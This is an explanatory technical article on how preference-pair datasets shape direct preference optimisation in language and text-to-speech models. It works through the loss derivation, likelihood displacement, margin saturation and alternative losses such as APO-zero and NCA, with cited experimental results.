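# How the construction of preference datasets determines the success of direct preference optimisation in language and speech models

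## What is direct preference optimisation, and what goes into its dataset?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model, most often a language model, on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each preference pair, one response is labelled chosen and the other rejected, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure behind the first popular chat assistants. Builders of text-to-speech (TTS) systems later adopted it too, because many of those systems are language models that generate pieces of sound.

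Standard DPO learns what makes a response good or bad from a dataset of response pairs fixed before training begins. It doesn't generate new responses during training or use a separate model of human preferences. With the same code and starting model, the choice of dataset alone can therefore determine whether training improves or damages the model.

### Imitation, then comparison

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. From the prompt and the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step draws one of them. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. Over hundreds of tokens such products shrink to almost nothing, so practitioners add logarithms instead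 (here the sum is −2.41). With x for the prompt, y for the response and π for the model, which the literature calls the policy,

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i \log \pi(y_i\mid y_{<i},x).$$

Responses sampled for the same prompt vary, and some are much better than others. Preference training depends on these differences in quality.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It trains the model to imitate good responses to prompts by adjusting its parameters to make those responses more probable. SFT treats every token of a demonstration as correct, and the data contains no examples of what to avoid. Demonstrations are also expensive because people have to write them, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an excellent one.

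Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those easier judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which went into an SFT dataset of some 13,000 prompts. They also ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. In the last step, the language model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the probability of responses with high scores. A penalty kept the model close to its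 SFT version, because a model that moves far enough from it will produce bad responses that still score well. The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

To get scores out of comparisons, one needs an assumption about how quality and choice hang together. RLHF commonly borrows it from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Every response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that response y₁ beats response y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

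$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

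People sometimes choose the worse response, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. OpenAI's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted 72.4% of those contractors' choices and 69.6% of the other contractors' choices. A single label in a preference dataset is therefore weak evidence of quality, even when the labellers have passed a screening test.

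### The DPO loss

The last step of RLHF solves this problem:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues began from the exact solution, which was already known:

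$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice, and for that reason the formula had seen little direct use. Solving it for the reward gives

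$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. (This is also why the two responses must share a prompt.) Put the policy under training, π_θ, in the place of the ideal one, write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, and the reward model's loss turns into a loss on the language model itself:

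$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big),$$

averaged over the dataset. The expression inside the large brackets is the margin. No reward model appears anywhere, since β times a response's log-ratio now does that job.

With β = 0.1, a pair midway through training might have a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected response about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

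The gradient shows what the pair does to the model. With m for the margin,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and σ(−m) sets the size of the push. For the pair above, this weight is 0.378, down from 0.5 at the start. A pair that the policy still orders wrongly, with a margin of −0.5, gets a weight of 0.622. As a baseline, Rafailov and colleagues tried a method that raises one log-probability and lowers the other without this weight, and it produced summaries of Reddit posts that ended up repeating a single word dozens of times.

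The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin as +2 and −3, but in the first case the chosen response has become less probable than it was at the start, which is called likelihood displacement.

The setting β determines how far apart the log-ratios must be to produce a given margin. At β = 0.01, the pair in the example would have a margin of 0.05 and a weight of 0.488, almost the starting weight, and the log-ratios would have to be ten times as far apart to bring the loss down to 0.474. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

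Their summarisation results favoured DPO. When GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. These results came from small models, the largest with about 6 billion parameters. DPO also uses less memory. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory for standard RLHF and two for DPO. They also note that a separate reward model can smooth over wrong labels and can score fresh responses during training, whereas DPO tends to overfit its training pairs and suffers more from noise in them. DPO therefore requires more care over the data.

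### Speech as a sequence of tokens

A language model needs discrete units to predict, which text has but sound does not. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to convert speech into such units. In a typical codec, an encoder network turns each short frame of audio into a vector of numbers. A quantiser then finds the nearest vector in a numbered codebook and keeps only its number, which serves as the speech token. A decoder network turns the tokens back into sound. One codebook of about a thousand entries captures speech crudely, so many codecs use several in sequence, each encoding the error left by the ones before it. EnCodec, a widely used codec, has 75 frames per second and up to 32 tokens per frame.

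Codecs of this sort produce acoustic tokens, which preserve as much of the signal as they can. Semantic tokens keep mainly the phonetic content and come from models that learned to represent speech for tasks such as recognition. Alibaba's CosyVoice systems take a related approach, placing the quantiser inside a speech recogniser. *CosyVoice* (2024) treats speech synthesis as an ordinary language-model task, with text as the prompt and speech tokens as the response. Its successor, CosyVoice 2, has three modules, according to *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026). A language model predicts speech tokens from text, a second network converts the tokens into a spectrogram, and a vocoder converts that into a waveform. To have the system imitate a voice, the user supplies a short recording and its transcript. Both go before the new text, and the language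 model continues in the same style.

DPO can be applied to such a system because its language model assigns a probability to each next token. *TaDiCodec* (2025) gives the training objective for its speech tokens as the same sum of next-token log-probabilities as above, with sound in place of words. So log π(y|x) is defined for an utterance, and the DPO loss applies unchanged. *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this loss on a model with 1.15 billion parameters, trained on 55,000 hours of English speech.

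One practical difference with speech is sequence length. Tian and colleagues' codec produces 50 frames per second with 8 codes each, so ten seconds of speech, perhaps twenty-five words, become 4,000 codes. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) uses 25 tokens per second, or 250 for the same utterance. Because log-ratios are sums over tokens, a shift of 0.001 in the log-probability of each of 4,000 codes adds up to 4, twice the chosen response's log-ratio in the worked example. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues got their best results at β = 0.01, the smallest of the three values they tried. When they divided the log-probabilities by length, the choice of β mattered much less, though none of those runs beat the undivided loss at β = 0.01.

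What the tokens contain also affects what DPO can change. The tokens in CosyVoice 2 come from a tokeniser trained on speech recognition, so the second module needs a separate numerical summary of the speaker's voice. DPO trains only the language model. It can alter pronunciation, pacing and skipped words, but it should have less effect on timbre in a system of this design, and a pair whose utterances differ mainly in timbre may teach the model little. Acoustic tokens carry more of the voice, but *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) argues that codecs built to compress faithfully do not produce token sequences that suit next-token prediction.

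### When the model outputs continuous sound

Some recent TTS models don't generate tokens. VoxCPM2, for example, moves through an utterance step by step like a language model, but at each step it generates a patch of continuous numbers by flow matching. In training, the true patch x is mixed with random noise ε in proportion t, giving (1 − t)x + tε, and the network learns to predict the direction from data to noise, ε − x, by minimising squared error. To generate a patch, the system starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards. This produces speech without an explicit probability for the finished utterance, which the DPO loss needs to compute its ratios.

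Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization with LALM Feedback for Continuous Autoregressive Non-Verbal Vocalization Generation*, substitute the flow-matching error itself. They average it over all patches of an utterance X and compare the policy with the reference model:

$$\Delta_\theta(X)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM},\theta}(X)-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM},\mathrm{ref}}(X),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(X_l)-\Delta_\theta(X_w)]\big).$$

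The rejected utterance now comes first in the subtraction because a low error corresponds to a high probability. Hu and colleagues rightly call the error a surrogate, since they build the loss by analogy with DPO rather than from the derivation above. The loss also shares a weakness with DPO, because a larger error on the rejected utterance increases the margin just as well as a smaller error on the chosen one. They therefore add a second term that directly keeps the error on the chosen utterance low.

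They tested the approach on laughter, sighs and other non-verbal sounds, using a general audio-language model as a judge to score 1,600 test utterances. The starting model scored 73.96. The substitute loss alone raised this to 75.43, and the full recipe, which begins with a round of SFT on the chosen utterances, raised it to 75.80. Ratings from twelve native listeners per language also rose, from 2.71 to 2.80 for Chinese and from 3.07 to 3.19 for English, but each figure has an uncertainty of 0.09, so the ranges overlap. The results show at least a small benefit from the substitute loss, in one model and on one task.

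### Measuring generated speech

Most speech datasets and nearly all tests of the trained models rely on automatic measurements. Word error rate (WER) measures how accurately the speech reproduces the target text. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a speech recogniser's transcript, divided by the number of words in the target text. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the transcript drops the second "the", the WER is one in six, or 16.7%. Character error rate (CER) uses characters instead of words, which suits languages such as Chinese that are written without spaces between words. Lower rates are better, but both include any mistakes the recogniser makes.

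Speaker similarity (SIM) measures how closely the generated voice matches the one in the reference recording. A network trained to tell speakers apart converts each recording into a vector, called a speaker embedding, and SIM is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with a maximum of 1. Predicted quality scores come from networks trained on listeners' ratings to estimate how people would rate a recording, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Common examples are UTMOS, NISQA and DNSMOS.

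Tian and colleagues generated ten utterances for every test prompt and measured all of them, along with real recordings of the same sentences.

| | WER (%), mean | WER (%), best and worst of ten | SIM, mean | UTMOS, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 1.8 | – | 0.625 | 4.08 |
| Model before DPO | 4.5 | 1.4 and 13.5 | 0.635 | 3.80 |
| Model after DPO | 3.0 | 1.0 and 8.8 | 0.667 | 4.23 |

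The same model, given the same text and voice, can produce results as different as 1.4 and 13.5 from one draw to the next, and a preference dataset is built from such differences. Human speech does not reach a WER of zero. Even before DPO, the model's voice scored slightly closer to the reference clip than the real speaker's did, so a high SIM does not mean that a recording is more authentic.

Choosing the best of several samples can also make these numbers look better. For its TTS comparison, *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) generates ten samples per prompt, keeps the one with the lowest WER as measured by a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper, and computes the final figure with the large version. Using a different recogniser for the final figure helps, but the figure still describes the best of ten attempts, not what a user who generates one utterance would hear.

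### The decisions behind a dataset

Anyone building a preference dataset must decide where the prompts and each response come from, who or what labels the responses, how to choose a pair from several candidates, how many pairs to make, and how many times to collect more. Rafailov and colleagues, in their experiment with film reviews, and Tian and colleagues, in theirs with read speech, made these choices as follows.

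| Decision | Film reviews (text) | Read sentences (speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 25,000 review openings of 2 to 8 tokens | Texts from the LibriSpeech training set, each with a 3-second clip of the speaker |
| Source of responses | Four samples from the SFT model | Ten samples from the TTS model |
| Labeller | A sentiment classifier | A speaker-similarity model, then also UTMOS and WER |
| Rule for picking pairs | All six pairs among the four samples | The best fifth as chosen, the worst fifth as rejected |
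| Number | 150,000 pairs | Enough for about 350 large-batch updates |
| Collection rounds | One | One, then a trial with three on a smaller set |

A text pair of this kind might continue the opening "I watched this film" with either "and laughed from beginning to end" or "and wanted my money back". The classifier scores the first continuation as more positive, so it becomes the chosen response. In the speech pair, both utterances are attempts at the same sentence in the same voice. The chosen one sounds close to the speaker in the clip, while the rejected one sounds more like someone else. Their transcripts might be identical.

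Other teams made different choices on nearly every line of the table. For their prompts, Hu and colleagues inserted tags such as laughter at random into 2,500 real transcripts, and had a language model write another 2,500 in which the tag fitted the context. They used the randomly tagged prompts to provoke failures, since a model that guesses from the context where people laugh, instead of following the tag, will get them wrong.

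Responses can come from the model being trained, in which case they are called on-policy, or from any other source, in which case they are off-policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained a dialogue model on 170,000 conversations released by the AI company Anthropic, with responses from a large language model that the researchers could not identify. They had no matching SFT model to use as the reference, so they first made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

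The labeller can be a person, a classifier, a judge model or an answer key. *Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) turned question-answering datasets into preference pairs with no new labelling. It used the correct answer as the chosen response and a randomly drawn wrong answer as the rejected one. For reading-comprehension questions that had an answer in the passage, the rejected response was "unanswerable". Such labels are as accurate as the answer key, but this method works only for questions that have a right answer.

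Hu and colleagues had ten candidates for each prompt and kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring, which turned 50,000 utterances into 5,000 pairs. They wanted clear contrasts and no doubtful comparisons from the middle of the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues instead used every comparison in a ranking, up to 36 from nine responses. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent, and when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by processing all comparisons for a prompt together. The number of pairs can therefore overstate how much information a dataset contains.

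Most of OpenAI's comparisons used responses from SFT models, but a smaller part used responses from models already trained with PPO, so labellers also judged responses closer to the current model's. A DPO dataset built in one round contains only responses that some model produced before training, and these stay the same as the policy changes. Tian and colleagues instead generated new pairs from the DPO-trained model after each of three rounds, using a smaller part of LibriSpeech because of the cost.

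## What does the DPO loss do with the pairs it is given?

The dataset determines which policy has the lowest DPO loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) derives a formula for that policy. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Before then, the network can behave in ways the formula doesn't predict, such as making the chosen responses less probable.

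### The policy with the lowest loss

For one prompt x, let π_w(y|x) be the share of chosen responses that are y, and π_l(y|x) the share of rejected ones. Pan and colleagues assume that the two responses in a pair come from independent draws, one from each distribution. The policy that minimises the loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

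where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

Their proof takes the derivative of the loss with respect to each probability, but counting pairs leads to the same result with less algebra. Take two responses, a and b. Because the draws are independent, a beats b with frequency π_w(a)π_l(b), and b beats a with frequency π_w(b)π_l(a). Among the pairs that contain both, a therefore wins a share

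$$p=\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\Big).$$

If m is the margin of a over b, the average loss on these pairs is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). This is lowest when σ(m) = p, so m has to equal the difference inside the large brackets. A single policy achieves this for all pairs of responses, the one where β log(π/π_ref) equals log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives the formula.

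The expression for p has exactly the Bradley–Terry form, with log(π_w/π_l) as the reward. Pan and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model, but the independence assumption implies that model, at least for the win rates in the dataset.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the rejected ones come from the reference model:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
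| Reference model and rejected responses | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chosen responses | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.089 | 0.017 |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000003 | almost 0 |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses, as perfect imitation would. At β = 0.5 the ratios are squared, and at β = 0.1 they are raised to the tenth power. B makes up 30% of the chosen responses but still vanishes, because it is more common among the rejected ones. Real training stops long before this point, but it moves the policy in this direction.

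Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and their experiments support this. However, the formula contains only the ratio of a response's share of the chosen responses to its share of the rejected ones. A fourth response that made up 1% of the chosen responses and 0.1% of the rejected ones would have a ratio of 10, and at β = 0.1 it would gain far more than A. If the chosen responses come from a source that the rejected ones never resemble, such as human recordings paired with synthetic speech, the denominator is zero. The loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows.

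Independence is also a strong assumption. If a prompt has two possible responses, equally probable under the reference model, and every pair contains one of each, with the first winning 90% of the time, then the shares are (0.9, 0.1) among the chosen responses and (0.1, 0.9) among the rejected ones. At β = 1, the formula gives the first response odds of 81 to 1, but the loss is lowest at σ(m) = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Datasets that pair the best and worst of several samples have some of this dependence, so the formula is a rough guide for them.

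### Responses that appear in no pair

Pan and colleagues also prove a coverage theorem. They argue that if a good response is outside the distribution the pairs are drawn from, a training step leaves its probability unchanged, so DPO cannot promote it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states the same result. The argument is that the loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the dataset, so its derivative with respect to the probability of any other response is zero.

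This can't be literally true, because probabilities must add up to one. In the example with A, B and C, suppose their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the only pair prefers A to B. The model is a table with one adjustable score per response, and it computes probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their sum. DPO raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, leaving C's unchanged. After a change of 0.5 each way, the probabilities are 0.353, 0.325 and 0.322. C's probability rises even though C appears in no pair, because B loses more probability than A gains.

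A language model isn't a table, either. The proof treats the log-ratio of each response as a separate quantity that a training step can change on its own, whereas in a network the same weights produce all of them. With η for the learning rate, a small step on one pair changes the log-probability of any response y by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

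Training on a pair also changes the probability of a response outside it, unless the weight changes that separate the pair happen to have no effect on that response. Kim and colleagues saw this when they trained a model for one step on a single pair. The chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable. Unrelated responses hardly changed in probability, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable.

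A lemma in the same work describes the situation better than the theorem does, because it shows that the loss leaves the probabilities of responses outside the dataset unconstrained. If a dataset only compares A with B, and the reference model is the same, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.06, 0.02 and 0.92. A is three times as probable as B in both, and nothing in the loss depends on C.

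Both groups' practical advice to include good responses in the data still holds, but less strongly. The loss does not directly raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the dataset. That probability can still rise as a side effect, for instance because the response resembles a chosen one, but so can the probability of a bad response.

### Likelihood displacement

At β = 0.1, log-ratios of −10 for the chosen response and −60 for the rejected one give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, about a hundredth of the starting value. Yet the chosen response is only 1/22,000 as likely as it was under the reference model, and the probability that both responses lost has moved to other responses.

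Several groups, including Pal and colleagues, noticed in 2024 that the likelihood of chosen responses tends to fall in this way. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain likelihood are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data as well as on the training pairs.

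Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to training on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained three small models with DPO on a single randomly selected prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The figures below are averages at the point of the largest fall.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Opposite or weaker answers that gained |
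|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none of note |

In the last row, most of the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the displacement was benign. Displacement became catastrophic when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings.

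Unlike in the table model above, the chosen response can become less probable in a language model, because words share features. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector, compares it with a stored vector for each token, and gives a high probability to tokens whose vectors point the same way. If the token vectors are held fixed, DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first coordinate measures negation and the second brevity, and that No is (2, 1), Never is (3, 0) and Yes is (−2, 1). If No is chosen and Never is rejected, the difference is (−1, 1). Adding this to the text's vector changes the score of No by −1, of Never by −3 and of Yes by +3. If No started at a probability of 0.85, Never at 0.05 and Yes at 0.10, the new probabilities are about 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. No has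 become more probable relative to Never, as DPO is designed to achieve, but the model now usually answers Yes.

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that predicts the fall. They add up the model's internal vectors at every position of each response, giving H_w for the chosen one and H_l for the rejected one, and compute

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

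A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the measure, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used text dataset, by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance didn't predict the fall in these experiments, although Pal and colleagues had linked it to pairs that differ by only a few edits.

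A long rejected response raises the score almost automatically, because the internal vectors of current models nearly all point in broadly similar directions. Razin and colleagues therefore had to correct for length before using the score to filter data.

Their most worrying result was that safety training with DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe prompt twice, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and broke ties with a reward model. The model was already fairly safe, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs cut its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop. Most of those pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer, so their labels favoured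 refusal over compliance, as intended.

Two recordings of the same sentence in the same voice also have much in common, so speech pairs might be prone to displacement. But Razin and colleagues tested only text, and their score depends on a model's internal vectors, so how alike two recordings sound is not enough to tell whether displacement will occur.

### A fall doesn't always do harm

DPO has improved many chat models despite displacement, and Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured the log-ratio of every token. Most were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically about −10. A few outlier tokens therefore accounted for much of the fall in a response's probability, while the model's probabilities for most of the text changed little.

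The effect of a log-ratio depends on how it is distributed across the response's tokens. If a total of −10 is spread evenly over 400 tokens, each token becomes only 2.5% less probable. If it all falls on one token, that token becomes nearly impossible in that position and the others are unaffected. The model would then hardly ever produce the chosen response, but it could write just as well as before if it has acceptable alternatives to that token.

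Im and colleagues' results support this, with some reservations. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, DPO raised Llama's length-corrected win rate from 18.8% to 21.7%. But Llama's average over seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by 3.25 points. They also tried a variant called N-DPO, which uses length-normalised probabilities and penalises any change in the total probability of the pair. It reduced displacement, reached a win rate of 25.0% and gained 3.04 points on the benchmarks. So DPO can improve a model even while the probability of the chosen responses falls, but a loss that limits the fall may improve it more.

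### Easy pairs and the saturated margin

The weight σ(−m) on a pair's gradient drops from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A pair whose responses the model can't yet tell apart therefore has 75 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 5. This is useful when the model has nothing left to learn from the high-margin pair, but a large margin doesn't guarantee that.

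If the chosen utterance pronounces a name correctly with no background hiss, and the rejected one gets the name wrong and hisses, the model can separate the two by hiss alone because the hiss affects every frame. Once it does, the weight is close to zero and the pair provides almost no further training on the name. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a model trained with this kind of loss exploits any difference between the two responses, relevant or not.

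Long sequences make saturation easier to reach. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires log-ratios that differ by 50, which is 0.1 per token for a text of 500 tokens. The difference is only 0.0125 per code for ten seconds of speech from Tian and colleagues' codec, which produces 4,000 codes in that time. A smaller β postpones saturation, but the policy may have moved far from the reference model by then.

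Contradictory labels can stop the margin from growing. If one response beats another in seven of ten comparisons, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85 and rises if the margin grows further. Most pairs in a preference dataset occur only once, with one label. For these pairs, increasing the margin always lowers the loss, but by less and less as the margin grows.

Saturation also makes displacement hard to undo. In the example with log-ratios of −10 and −60, the margin is 5, so the upward push on the chosen response has shrunk to about 1/75 of its initial strength.

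### Changing the loss

The simplest repair is to add an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The setting γ determines the strength of the extra push, which doesn't weaken as the margin grows. Hu and colleagues' additional term for continuous speech works similarly. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more.

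However, an SFT term makes the chosen response more probable whether or not it is good. Im and colleagues compared DPO plus an SFT term, Pal and colleagues' variant DPOP, which also supports the chosen response, and their own N-DPO. Each table cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) and then the average change on the seven benchmarks.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
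|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPOP | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

With the SFT term, Llama's win rate fell to less than a quarter of its starting value. The data may be part of the reason. According to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, so imitating those responses could easily make a Llama model worse. That doesn't explain why OLMo, which started out much weaker, also got worse.

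Other losses score the two responses separately. Write r_w and r_l for β times the log-ratio of the chosen and the rejected response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l).$$

Each term depends on only one response, so the loss keeps pushing the chosen response up no matter how far the rejected one has fallen. The push on each response is proportional to σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is largest at r = 0 and shrinks as r moves away from 0 in either direction.

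Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), from *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024), starts from a different problem: given a single response, decide whether it came from the ideal policy or from the original model. The general loss handles any number of scored responses. For a pair where all the reward weight is on the chosen response, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

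The first term raises the probability of the chosen response, and the second lowers it. They balance at σ(r_w) = 2/3, or r_w ≈ 0.69. At β = 0.1 this is a log-ratio of 6.9, so the probability of the chosen response has a definite target of about a thousand times its original value. The last term lowers the probability of the rejected response.

The three losses behave very differently once the scores have changed. The table shows the push on each response's log-probability in units of β, with positive numbers for upward pushes and negative numbers for downward ones.

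| r_w and r_l | DPO: chosen, rejected | APO-zero: chosen, rejected | NCA: chosen, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.25, −0.25 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| −1 and −6 | +0.007, −0.007 | +0.197, −0.002 | +0.597, −0.001 |
| +2.5 and −2.5 | +0.007, −0.007 | +0.070, −0.070 | −0.386, −0.038 |

The middle row is the displaced pair from before. DPO has almost stopped updating on it, while APO-zero and NCA still push the chosen response back up. If r_w had fallen to −10, APO-zero's push would be negligible and NCA's would be close to 1, so of the two only NCA can recover a response that has fallen very far. Neither can guarantee a rise, because training on other pairs changes the same weights. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that when human recordings were the chosen responses for the speech model CosyVoice, DPO lowered the recordings'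 likelihood, whereas APO-zero and NCA raised it.

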